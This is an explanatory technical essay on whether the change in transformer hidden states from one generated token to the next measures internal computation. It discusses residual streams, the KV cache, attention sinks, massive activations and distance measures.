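# Does per-token representational change measure internal computation in transformers?

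## What a transformer does at each generated token

A transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, it computes a stack of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, one after each of its layers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Over a trace of several thousand tokens, the vectors change by varying amounts from one token to the next, and some researchers treat the size of the change as a sign of how much reasoning is going on. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, associate large changes in particular layers with internal computation, though they call their score a descriptive statistic. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025),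 in *Tracing the Traces*, use related measurements, averaged over blocks of 500 tokens, to predict which traces will end in a correct answer. Whether such changes measure computation depends on what the vectors are and how one token's vectors relate to the next token's.

### One generation step

Suppose the text so far ends in the word "chord". To continue it, the model first looks up the embedding of "chord", a fixed vector that represents that token wherever it occurs. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open model in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

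The embedding is the opening value of the residual stream, the vector a transformer keeps for one token position and to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions: every earlier position offers a key and a value, two vectors that the layer computes from that position's residual stream, and the current position offers a query. The match between the query and each key sets a weight, and attention adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream. A feed-forward network then works on the current position alone and adds its own output. Write $h_t^{l}$ for the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $l=0$ for the embedding. Then, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, set it out,

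$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $a_t^{l}$ is what attention adds and $m_t^{l}$ what the feed-forward network adds. Unrolled over all $L$ layers, the last hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers contributed:

$$h_t^{L} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}\right)$$

Nothing here overwrites the stream. A layer can get rid of something only by adding a vector that points the other way.

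After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the output layer uses the result to compute one score for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again with that token as input. One such pass is a generation step. Most current models also normalise the stream before each attention and feed-forward computation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that with RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, multiplying the input by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the length of the last hidden state in a model that uses RMSNorm therefore doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

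### Every token passes through every layer

A standard transformer runs every token through all of its layers, even when the token is easy to predict. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, considers this wasteful because a common token in a predictable phrase gets the same processing as a rare token in an unfamiliar one. At the same position in the text, a comma and the decisive digit of a calculation require the same number of multiplications. A token therefore cannot be idle by skipping layers, but it may be idle in other ways, for example if the layers add nothing that the answer depends on.

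The amount of computation in attention does vary, because attention compares the current position with every earlier one. Step 2,000 needs about twice as many comparisons as step 1,000. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that each added token raises the capacity of later steps by a fixed amount, whatever the token is. A plot of arithmetic per token over a long trace would rise slowly, with no bump where the problem gets hard.

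Some transformers vary the amount of computation per token. Mohammed trained small gates that let a token bypass part of a layer. By his count, they saved 54.9% of token-layer operations on a copying task and 22.5% on sorting, which does look like more work for the harder task. The models had at most about 6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called "experts". Routers usually pick a fixed number of experts, so the computation per token stays constant. LongCat-Flash includes some experts that do no computation, so the number of working experts varies between tokens, with an average near 8 and a standard deviation that grew to 3 during training. Depth-recurrent transformers also vary the computation, by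 applying one block of layers a variable number of times.

With early exit, a token skips the remaining layers once its prediction looks settled. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a practical obstacle to this method. The skipped layers have no keys or values for that token, so later tokens cannot attend to it there.

In all these systems, one can count the layers or experts that process each token. Furuya and Tanimura, and Vilas and colleagues, measured ordinary models, where this count is the same for every token. If temporal change (the distance between the hidden states of two successive generated tokens at the same layer) measures computation in these models, it must measure something other than the amount of arithmetic.

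### Successive tokens have separate streams

After processing "chord", if the next token is "into", the model starts a new residual stream from the embedding of "into", not from the final vector for "chord". Recurrent neural networks, an older design, keep one state vector and revise it at each word, so the distance between successive states is the size of the revision. Fernando and Guitchounts note that transformers have no such built-in development over time, and they study how the residual stream evolves from layer to layer.

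Temporal change in a transformer therefore measures the distance between the results of two computations. A large distance does not show that either computation took much work. For example, 2 + 2 and 900 + 100 each take one addition, but their answers differ by 996.

No single vector moves from token to token during a trace, which is easy to forget when Vilas and colleagues describe the distance that the model's internal state travels. Their averages over 500 tokens may still change in an informative way as a solution moves from one stage to the next. Attention also connects the separate streams, so the computation at "into" uses results that the layers computed at "chord". Some of the difference between the vectors at these two tokens may well come from new results, but the distance alone doesn't show how much.

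### What one step leaves for the next

After each generation step, the system keeps the token it produced. Nearly all working systems also store the keys and values computed during the step, in what is called the KV cache. The cache speeds up generation, because without it the software would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

The keys and values at a given layer are computed from the stream as it enters that layer, so later positions can use the intermediate results of "chord" at that depth and above. No layer computes keys or values from the last layer's output, so that output affects later positions only through the token chosen from it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) says that whatever the final hidden state represented beyond the chosen word, such as a close call between two continuations, disappears when the model commits to a token. This is true of the final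 hidden state but overstates the loss for the step as a whole, because what the lower layers computed is still in the cache. The paper also describes an exception, Coconut, which feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a word.

All this seems to clash with the State over Tokens framework of Levy and colleagues, which holds that the text is the only thing that persists from one step to the next. They write generation as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes the text so far and returns one more token:

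$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps and $\oplus$ means "append". They compare the process to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and whose memory is wiped after each word. The words on the board only have to let the person continue solving the problem, and need not describe the thinking that produced them.

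Distinguishing information from completed computation resolves the conflict. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the cache holds nothing the model would not recompute from the tokens using its weights. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generating 30 tokens with the cache and 30 with a full rerun of the text at every step. The tokens were identical in all six models, including Gemma 3 4B. A quicker reconstruction did fail on Gemma, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a recent window of text. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. Qasim and colleagues attribute the drop to the quicker reconstruction, which ignored the window's masking and position numbering.

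In practice the equivalence holds only up to rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without the cache, and the two versions of the text diverged in every case. With 32-bit numbers the differences in tokens vanished. Qasim and colleagues also used a 16-bit format and saw no divergence, but they tested other models and compared only 30 tokens rather than up to 128, so the two results are compatible. The differences come from the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers, and the cache carries no extra information. Running a finished trace back through the model to record hidden states may therefore give slightly different vectors from those that produced the trace.

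The cache holds intermediate results that may not appear in the text. Suppose the middle layers compute the number 42 at some position, but the output token is "so". Later positions can still use the 42 through that position's keys and values. If the cache is deleted and the text is rerun, the layers compute 42 again at the same position. The whiteboard analogy slightly understates this, because a person with a wiped memory gets back only the words, while the transformer also gets back every intermediate result behind them. Useful computation could therefore happen at a position even if its output token is unrelated to the problem.

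### From the current token to the next one

Each stream begins as the embedding of the token just read and has to end as a prediction of the next token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracks this change with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a middle-layer hidden state to read it as a next-token prediction. In one passage about the Fourier transform, the token after "chord" is "into". In Gemma-2-2B, the position of "chord" decodes to "chord" or "chords" up to layer 10, to "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and to "into" from layer 18 on. Neighbouring positions decode less cleanly, several of them to unrelated fragments of programming code in the middle layers. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the switch from the current token to the next came at around layer 17 of 26. Two other models showed a similar shift at different depths,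 and tokens within one sentence can also switch at different layers.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found a compatible result using short family stories that end just before a word such as "grandson". In all the models they tested, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

The prediction appears to form late partly because the logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes it in the same form as the last layer, which may not be true. Lombardo and colleagues trained a correction for each layer of eight models and found that the model's final prediction already ranks first at about 20% of positions after layer 1, compared with almost none using the plain logit lens. The prediction seems to build up from the start, alongside a strong trace of the input word that fades only deep in the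 network. The distance between two successive tokens' representations therefore mostly reflects the difference between their input words in the early layers and between their predictions in the last ones, with a mixture in between.

A model may not use all the information that can be read from its hidden states. Activation patching tests whether it does by replacing an internal vector with one from another run and checking whether the output changes. Curth and colleagues changed one family relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then put a single hidden state from the original run into the run on the altered story. When the original answer returned, that position and layer held the information that mattered.

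Most of the evidence for temporal change consists of AUROCs, which are a much weaker kind of test. Each trace gets a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a random correct trace scores higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.7 means the correct trace scores higher in 70% of such pairs. It doesn't show why the scores differ, and a correct answer doesn't necessarily involve more computation than an incorrect one.

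## What it could mean for a token to be idle

Suppose a reasoning model writes "Right, so 47 + 38 is 85." Most readers would guess that it did some work just before "85" and hardly any at the comma. That guess could mean at least five different things, and a token position can be busy in one way and idle in another:

1. Arithmetic: the hardware multiplies and adds numbers for this token. An idle token would skip the layers, which a standard transformer doesn't allow.
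2. Writing: the layers add something substantial to the residual stream. At an idle position they add almost nothing compared with what the stream already holds.
3. Effect: what the layers write changes the later output. At an idle position, an experimenter could delete it and get the same text.
4. Information: the position provides something that the model could not already use. An idle position only repeats what was just as easy to get elsewhere.
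5. Progress: the position takes a step towards solving the problem. An idle one leaves the solution as far away as before.

Writing is fairly easy to measure. The length of what layer $l$ adds, $a_t^l + m_t^l$, is exactly the layer-wise change, the distance between the hidden states of one token at two successive layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divide it by the length of the stream that the layer starts from:

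$$\frac{\lVert a_t^{l}+m_t^{l}\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t^{l-1}\rVert_2}$$

When Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, processed ten school mathematics problems, the ratio fell sharply about halfway through the layers and rose again only in the last few.

A small addition can still have a large effect, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and compared the results with a normal run. Late layers mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the next token. The researchers then skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made hardly any difference there, except for a few layers at the very top. A claim about a layer's effect therefore needs to specify whether it means the effect on the next token or on later ones. At a dot in a row of dots, the late layers could be helping to predict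 another dot while contributing nothing to the answer.

The definition of information includes the words "could not already use" because of sums like 47 + 38. The answer follows from the question, so strictly speaking "85" adds nothing new, but once an earlier position has computed it, later positions don't have to use layers to compute it again. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs that models build up sub-results within a single pass, with the later steps of a problem handled in later layers, and found none. If they are right, results from earlier positions matter a good deal. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber) estimates new information from how well a model can predict its own future hidden states.

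Progress depends on the problem. The same "85" is a step in one task and padding in another.

### Heads that park their attention

The best-studied kind of idleness occurs in attention heads, not tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, which match queries with keys in parallel, each with its own parameters. A function called softmax turns a head's matches into attention weights that add up to 1, so the head can't give every position zero weight, even when none is useful for the current token. In trained models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, often a special marker with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

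In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream, and dormant if it contributes very little. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters. Most characters were drawn with fixed probabilities that depended on the previous character, but after any of three trigger characters the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the character to be copied at triggers and to the sink everywhere else. When they deleted the head's output, copying became worse than guessing, while the other predictions stayed as good as before. They also found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

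In the toy model, the feed-forward network made the ordinary predictions while the attention head was dormant, so a dormant head does not show that a token is idle.

There is a mathematical reason for heads to behave this way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger position and zero at every other position. If a head spread its weight over ordinary tokens at the other positions, it would have to turn those tokens into near-zero values to output zero there, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. Ran-Milo proves that a single softmax layer can approach a perfect score only by putting nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. With ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to 1, the same task needs no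 sink. The theorem covers one simple task, and its experiments used small synthetic models, but Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B that works much like this, with an apostrophe as the trigger.

A head parked on an attention sink can still contribute to the hidden state. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same attention pattern can have two functions. Some sinks have tiny value vectors, so the head adds almost nothing. Others have value vectors of ordinary size, and the head spreads shared information by adding roughly the same vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, an image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had normal ones. Setting the tiny values to zero changed little, but removing the contribution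 of the others changed the final representations. Their evidence from full-size models is limited to images, so it remains unclear how often language models use the second kind. When a head adds the same vector at two positions, that vector cancels when one hidden state is subtracted from the other, so temporal change would not detect it.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) attribute another role to sinks in language models, biasing some heads towards nearby words. They also suppressed sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo, whose proof applies to plain softmax attention. Several recent designs let a head contribute little to the output without using a sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Qwen3-Next uses gates on the attention output, and GPT-OSS uses a learned bias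 that absorbs attention not needed for any token. Furuya and Tanimura's test models included gpt-oss-20b, where a head could be dormant without concentrating its attention on any token.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of picking out inactive heads in 14 models by setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero and checking the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With the best method for each model, they could remove 12.2% of heads on average and keep accuracy within one percentage point. Choosing heads by their attention to the first token allowed only 4.6%. The length of a head's output, compared with other heads in its layer, was the most reliable guide and predicted the head's effect better than its attention pattern did. This is good evidence that inactive heads exist, but it reveals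 little about idle tokens, because the study averaged over whole texts and left the feed-forward networks to future work. A head that makes no difference to a multiple-choice answer might also matter in a long calculation.

The sink token's stream receives very large writes. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced a few enormous entries in it to an early feed-forward network. Later layers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those entries, until a late layer cancels them. The resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the text. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes it as lying almost entirely in directions that have no effect on the output layer. The vector still has a strong effect on the model, because it lets heads put attention on the sink token that they would otherwise have to put elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually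 Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how, when a cache keeps only recent tokens, prediction error rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and how keeping four of them fixes this. The largest vectors in the model are therefore important, but they contain almost no information about the problem.

### Five cases

The table applies the five meanings to ordinary things a model might write. Most entries for the repeated word come from direct measurements of a full-size model. The entries for the other examples follow from how the tasks work, with some support from related experiments.

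| What the model is doing | Arithmetic | Writing | Effect on later output | New usable information | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one word | Yes | Yes, very large | Yes, often harmful | Almost none | No |
| Copying a quotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Usually no |
| Recalling a fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the problem needs the fact |
| Carrying a digit in a sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
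| Writing a dot during a sum | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Repeated words can also become sinks. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why models that are told to repeat a word often drift into unrelated text. The first attention layer normally marks the opening token, and a neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to the token's hidden state. But an average over many copies of a word looks the same as the word alone, so after enough repeats the first layer marks the copies as well, and they become sinks. In Llama 2, the length of the copies' hidden states grew until it matched that of the opening token. Switching off the neurons responsible reduced these lengths.

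Yona and colleagues also prove that as a word is repeated, the representation of the latest repeat converges to that of the word alone, so the distance between successive repeats shrinks towards zero. Temporal change can therefore almost vanish where the layers write some of their largest vectors. The size of this effect in a real trace is uncertain, because the proof describes the limit of endless repetition and the check on Llama 2 used the output of the first attention layer after 500 repeats. A real trace would rarely contain that many copies of one word.

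Copying a quotation requires computation by the attention heads that find the next word, as Guo and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. But the quoted words are already in the text, where later positions can attend to them. Copying a number from the question into an equation might still count as progress, because it sets up the next step.

Whether a recalled fact is new depends on what one counts as already available. The model's weights contain the capital of Australia before the question arrives, but it is in neither the text nor the residual stream until some layer writes it to the residual stream. Furuya and Tanimura contrast multi-step computation with "passive factual recall", but recall is passive only in the sense that it may take a single step. When Csordás and colleagues replaced individual hidden states with an uninformative average, the input tokens of an arithmetic question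 mattered until about the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The results were less clear for a question that chained two facts, but there too they found no sign of useful computation in the second half of the layers. Two example prompts are limited evidence, but they give no reason to treat recall as idleness.

Carrying a digit is the only case that counts as computation in every column. If a model writes "carry the 1", it has worked something out, made the result easy to use and moved closer to the answer.

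The dot is the hard case. Experiments on filler tokens, which have no content about the problem, are needed to tell whether the layers at that position are working on the sum.

### From different vectors to reasoning

An inference from temporal change to reasoning has four steps:

1. The hidden states differ between successive tokens.
2. Computation at these tokens produced the difference.
3. That computation serves the task.
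4. Therefore the model was reasoning.

Recording the hidden states and comparing them arithmetically is enough to show that they differ, which they do for practically any text.

Computation explains the difference between the two positions only if the layers added different vectors to their hidden states. Furuya and Tanimura leave the embedding layer out of their score because changes there "reflect token-identity shifts rather than computational updates". But this removes the embeddings only at layer 0, and they remain part of every later hidden state. Subtracting the embeddings from those states, or comparing the same token in an easy and a hard problem, would give better evidence. Even then, what the layers added may have more to do with the word itself than with the problem.

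The claim that the computation serves the task matters most, and it requires effect, information and progress. Showing that the answer fails when a vector is deleted would not be enough, since deleting a sink can also ruin the output. Activation patching can provide better evidence. Suppose an experimenter takes the hidden state at "carry the 1" from one sum and puts it into another sum where nothing carries. If the next digit of the answer goes up by one, that state held the carry and the model used it.

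The choice of layer also matters. In the small reasoning model that Furuya and Tanimura examined first, temporal change separated correct from incorrect traces across a broad range of higher layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of the network has little effect on later tokens. The two groups tested different models, so the second finding doesn't refute the first, but a large difference high in the network could mostly reflect the choice of the next word.

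The last step needs a definition of reasoning. If recalling one relevant fact counts, the earlier steps may be enough. If reasoning means combining several intermediate results, the evidence has to show that later results depend on earlier ones. A correlation between temporal change and correct answers links the first step to the last without testing the steps between. That is fine for predicting which answers are right, because prediction doesn't require knowing why the score works.

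Inferring idleness from small change requires the further assumption that useful computation always makes successive hidden states differ by a lot. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. A model can do substantial computation at each of two positions and still produce similar vectors, for instance when both positions keep the same intermediate result available.

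## How change between tokens is measured, and what produces it

Whether two hidden states count as similar depends on how one measures the distance between them. The usual choice is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line length of the difference between two vectors. Furuya and Tanimura use it for both temporal and layer-wise change:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}(t,l)=\lVert h_t^{l}-h_{t-1}^{l}\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}(t,l)=\lVert h_t^{l}-h_t^{l-1}\rVert_2$$

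A 5,000-token trace from a 36-layer model gives almost 185,000 values of temporal change, one for each pair of successive tokens at the embedding and at every layer.

The main alternative is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(h,h')=1-\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert_2\,\lVert h'\rVert_2}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. Doubling the length of one vector doesn't change the distance.

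In Furuya and Tanimura's results, the direction of movement alone predicts correct answers about as well as plain L2 distance does. This doesn't support their conclusion that the signal in reasoning models lies mainly in the size of the movement and not in its direction alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average L2 temporal change in Qwen3-8B ranked correct traces above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.82, while the cosine version scored 0.16. But the cosine version used cosine similarity, which falls as vectors move apart, so its ranking was reversed. Switching to cosine distance changes the score to 0.84. With the same correction for all 35 combinations of model and dataset, the cosine and L2 results never differ by more than 0.11.

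Researchers often mean-centre hidden states before computing a cosine, by subtracting the average hidden state over many tokens at the same layer. This does not affect L2 distances, because subtracting the same vector from both hidden states leaves their difference unchanged. It can change cosine distances a great deal, because the angle is then measured from the mean instead of from zero.

Getting one number per trace requires averaging over tokens and layers. Furuya and Tanimura's plain average includes the embedding layer, but their score, StALT, excludes it and gives most of the weight to the layers with the largest layer-wise change. The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the distance is measured. Suppose the hidden states alternate between (1,0) and (0,1). Successive vectors are always 1.41 apart, but the averages of two long blocks are both (0.5,0.5),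 so the distance between them is 0. Vilas and colleagues average over blocks of 500 tokens, so they measure slower changes than those from one token to the next.

"Representational change" can also mean drift between training checkpoints, which none of these quantities measures. Drift compares the hidden states that two versions of a model produce for the same token in the same text, whereas temporal change compares the hidden states that one version produces for different tokens. Furuya and Tanimura follow their score over a series of fine-tuning checkpoints, but they compute it separately within each checkpoint.

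### Embeddings and writes

Write each hidden state as $e_t+W_t^{l}$, where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $W_t^{l}$ the sum of what layers 1 to $l$ wrote at that position. Subtracting one hidden state from the next gives

$$h_t^{l}-h_{t-1}^{l}=(e_t-e_{t-1})+(W_t^{l}-W_{t-1}^{l})$$

Temporal change is the length of this sum. It depends on how much the writes at the two positions differ, so even large writes cancel if they are alike.

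Two-dimensional examples show the consequences. Suppose both tokens have the embedding (1,0) and the layers write (0,10) at both positions. Both hidden states are then (1,10), so temporal change is 0 despite the large writes. Now suppose the embeddings are (1,0) and (0,1) and the layers write nothing. Temporal change is then $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$, all of it from the embeddings. The table adds two mixed cases.

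| Embeddings | Writes | Hidden states | L2 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (1,0) | (0,10) and (0,10) | (1,10) and (1,10) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | none | (1,0) and (0,1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | (0,10) and (0,10) | (1,10) and (0,11) | 1.41 | 0.005 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | (0,10) and (1,9) | (1,10) and (1,10) | 0 | 0 |

Temporal change is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for computation, if computation means that layers write to the stream. Layers can write without producing temporal change even when the two tokens differ, because different writes can cancel the difference between their embeddings, as in the last row. In the third row, the layers write the same vector at both positions, which leaves the L2 distance the same as with no writes but reduces the cosine distance from 1 to 0.005.

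If temporal change is larger than the distance between the two embeddings, we can still infer that the layers wrote something at one or both positions. Trained layers nearly always do, so this inference tells us little. Subtracting the embedding distance from temporal change does not give the layers' contribution, because the difference between the embeddings and the difference between what the layers wrote may point in opposing directions. To find that contribution, we have to subtract the vectors first and then take the length of the result.

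### Habitual responses to a token

Removing the embeddings still leaves much of the token's identity in the hidden state, because what the layers add also depends on the token. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each vocabulary entry's hidden state over all its occurrences in a large body of text. They also measured the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, they used these attention averages, the input embeddings and the model's weights to reproduce how a token's average hidden state changes from layer to layer.

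A hidden state can then be split in another way, into the average $c^{l}$ for its token $x_t$ at that layer and a remainder $r_t^{l}$ that depends on the context:

$$h_t^{l}-h_{t-1}^{l}=\big(c^{l}(x_t)-c^{l}(x_{t-1})\big)+\big(r_t^{l}-r_{t-1}^{l}\big)$$

The first bracket contains the embeddings and what the layers usually add at those tokens regardless of the surrounding text, so only the second bracket can reflect the specific problem being solved.

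The average behaviour of attention heads can account for nearly all of what a model's attention does. Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its average behaviour in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. Early in training, the replacement did not worsen the models' predictions of real text. A model with these averaged heads would still show temporal change at practically every token, since the average hidden states of different tokens differ. Later in training, the real heads diverged from their averages, around the time the models began to pick up patterns from their input text.

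Layer-wise change is also partly predictable from the vector that enters the layer. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) studies the average hidden state of all positions that precede the same next token. In Pythia-160M, one fixed matrix and one fixed offset per layer explained 57% to 91% of the variation in how these averages moved from one layer to the next. Individual hidden states followed such fixed rules less closely than the averages, as one would expect if context matters.

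Lys and colleagues found that in late layers, hidden states reflect the next prediction more than the current token. When a model writes "47 + 38 is 85.", it predicts a number after "is" and a full stop after "85", so its last layers must produce different vectors at those two tokens. The distance between the vectors could be just as large if the model had copied the 85 from the question instead of computing it.

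Middle layers seem to depend less on the exact tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote program code so that it was split into different tokens, and compared Qwen-32B's hidden states before and after. In most cases, the hidden states were most similar in the middle layers and less similar again at the last layer. The comparison covers only one model and only code, but it is a good reason not to use one average over all layers to describe the whole network.

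### Longer vectors in later layers

Hidden states usually get longer with depth. In a 46-layer Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports an average length of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the end.

The L2 distance between two vectors of equal length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ is $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, which equals $r$ at 60 degrees. Two tokens whose vectors stay 60 degrees apart throughout this Gemma model would be 940 apart at the bottom and 42,900 apart at the top. If we summed their distances at the four layers listed above, the last layer would account for 64% of the total. A plain average of L2 distances over all layers therefore mostly measures the last layers, where successive predictions have the most influence.

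Normalisation removes this growth from the next layer's input, leaving only the vector's direction. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to the stream. Layer-wise change is 100 whatever the stream's length, but the addition turns a stream of length 940 by about 6 degrees and one of length 42,900 by about 0.13 degrees.

Cosine distance removes the effect of length, but a vector that all tokens share can distort it. This vector accounts for part of the growth in hidden-state length. Adler and colleagues found that the length of the average hidden state rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. A shared vector cancels in L2 distance but makes all hidden states point in similar directions, as in the third row of the table. Raw cosine distance can therefore fall from one layer to the next although the tokens are no closer together, so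 Adler and colleagues centre all their measurements.

Quemy deals with both problems by subtracting each layer's mean and then dividing by the spread of the hidden states around it, to find directions that can be compared across layers. Without a step like this, it is easy to mistake growth for a change in what the model represents. The emotion study found a dip in similarity in the last layers of Gemma and attributed it to a jump in vector length. That explanation is plausible, although the dip starts slightly before the jump.

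### A few very large coordinates

Very large entries in the hidden states of attention sinks can distort both distances. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In one example from Llama 2 7B, the four largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. In that model, massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates out of 4,096, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

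Outlier features, unlike massive activations, are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of them in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none at the same coordinates as the massive activations. The difference matters because a large value at two successive tokens distorts the measurement differently from a large value at only one of them.

Go back to the hidden states (1,0) and (0,1), with an L2 distance of 1.41 and a cosine distance of 1. Add a third coordinate of 1,000 to both, which gives (1,0,1000) and (0,1,1000). The L2 distance is still 1.41, because the large values cancel. The cosine distance becomes

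$$1-\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}001}\approx 0.000001$$

so that two vectors with nothing in common apart from the third coordinate look identical. If only the first vector has the extra 1,000, the cosine distance stays at 1 and the L2 distance jumps to about 1,000.

The large shared coordinate occurs in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent negation in four languages and found one extreme coordinate in each Gemma 3 model. Before they corrected for it, the cosine similarity between languages was 0.960 in the 4B model and 0.965 in the 12B model. A single large coordinate could produce similarities this high almost regardless of the other entries, so they may not reflect agreement between the languages. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the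 similarity by at most 0.002. Mean-centring also helps. Cosine similarities between Gemma 3's hidden states and the direction for a concept are very noisy until researchers subtract the mean, whereas the same comparison in Qwen3 models works without this step.

Massive activations at single tokens mainly affect L2 distance. Suppose that in Llama 2 7B the entries of 802 and 477 occur at the same full stop. Those two entries alone would give the vector a length of about 930, while 4,096 entries of median size would give it a length of about 13. Temporal change would rise sharply at the full stop and again at the next token. These jumps would tell us nothing about the problem the model is working on, because the values hardly vary with the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in this model with their averages over 100 texts, mean accuracy on five tests was 68.94%,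 against 68.95% before. When they set the activations to zero, accuracy fell to 36.75%.

It is less clear how often this happens within a reasoning trace. Furuya and Tanimura leave out prompt tokens, which for a model like Llama 2 7B would normally include the first token and the first full stop or line break. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that even in models with massive activations at many kinds of token, most of these activations occur early in the text. The effect on a long trace may well be small, but it is easy to check by removing the affected tokens.

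The measured change also depends on the layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen3 8B, one of the models Furuya and Tanimura tested, appear in the seventh of 36 layers and persist until the last two layers cancel them. These activations can therefore distort distances in the middle of the network, but not at the bottom or the top.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the large values arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working space and output, by giving small models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the output. The large values reappeared in the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made them larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making their models worse at predicting text.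 The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the design. Anyone measuring change between tokens therefore has to check each new model for large coordinates.

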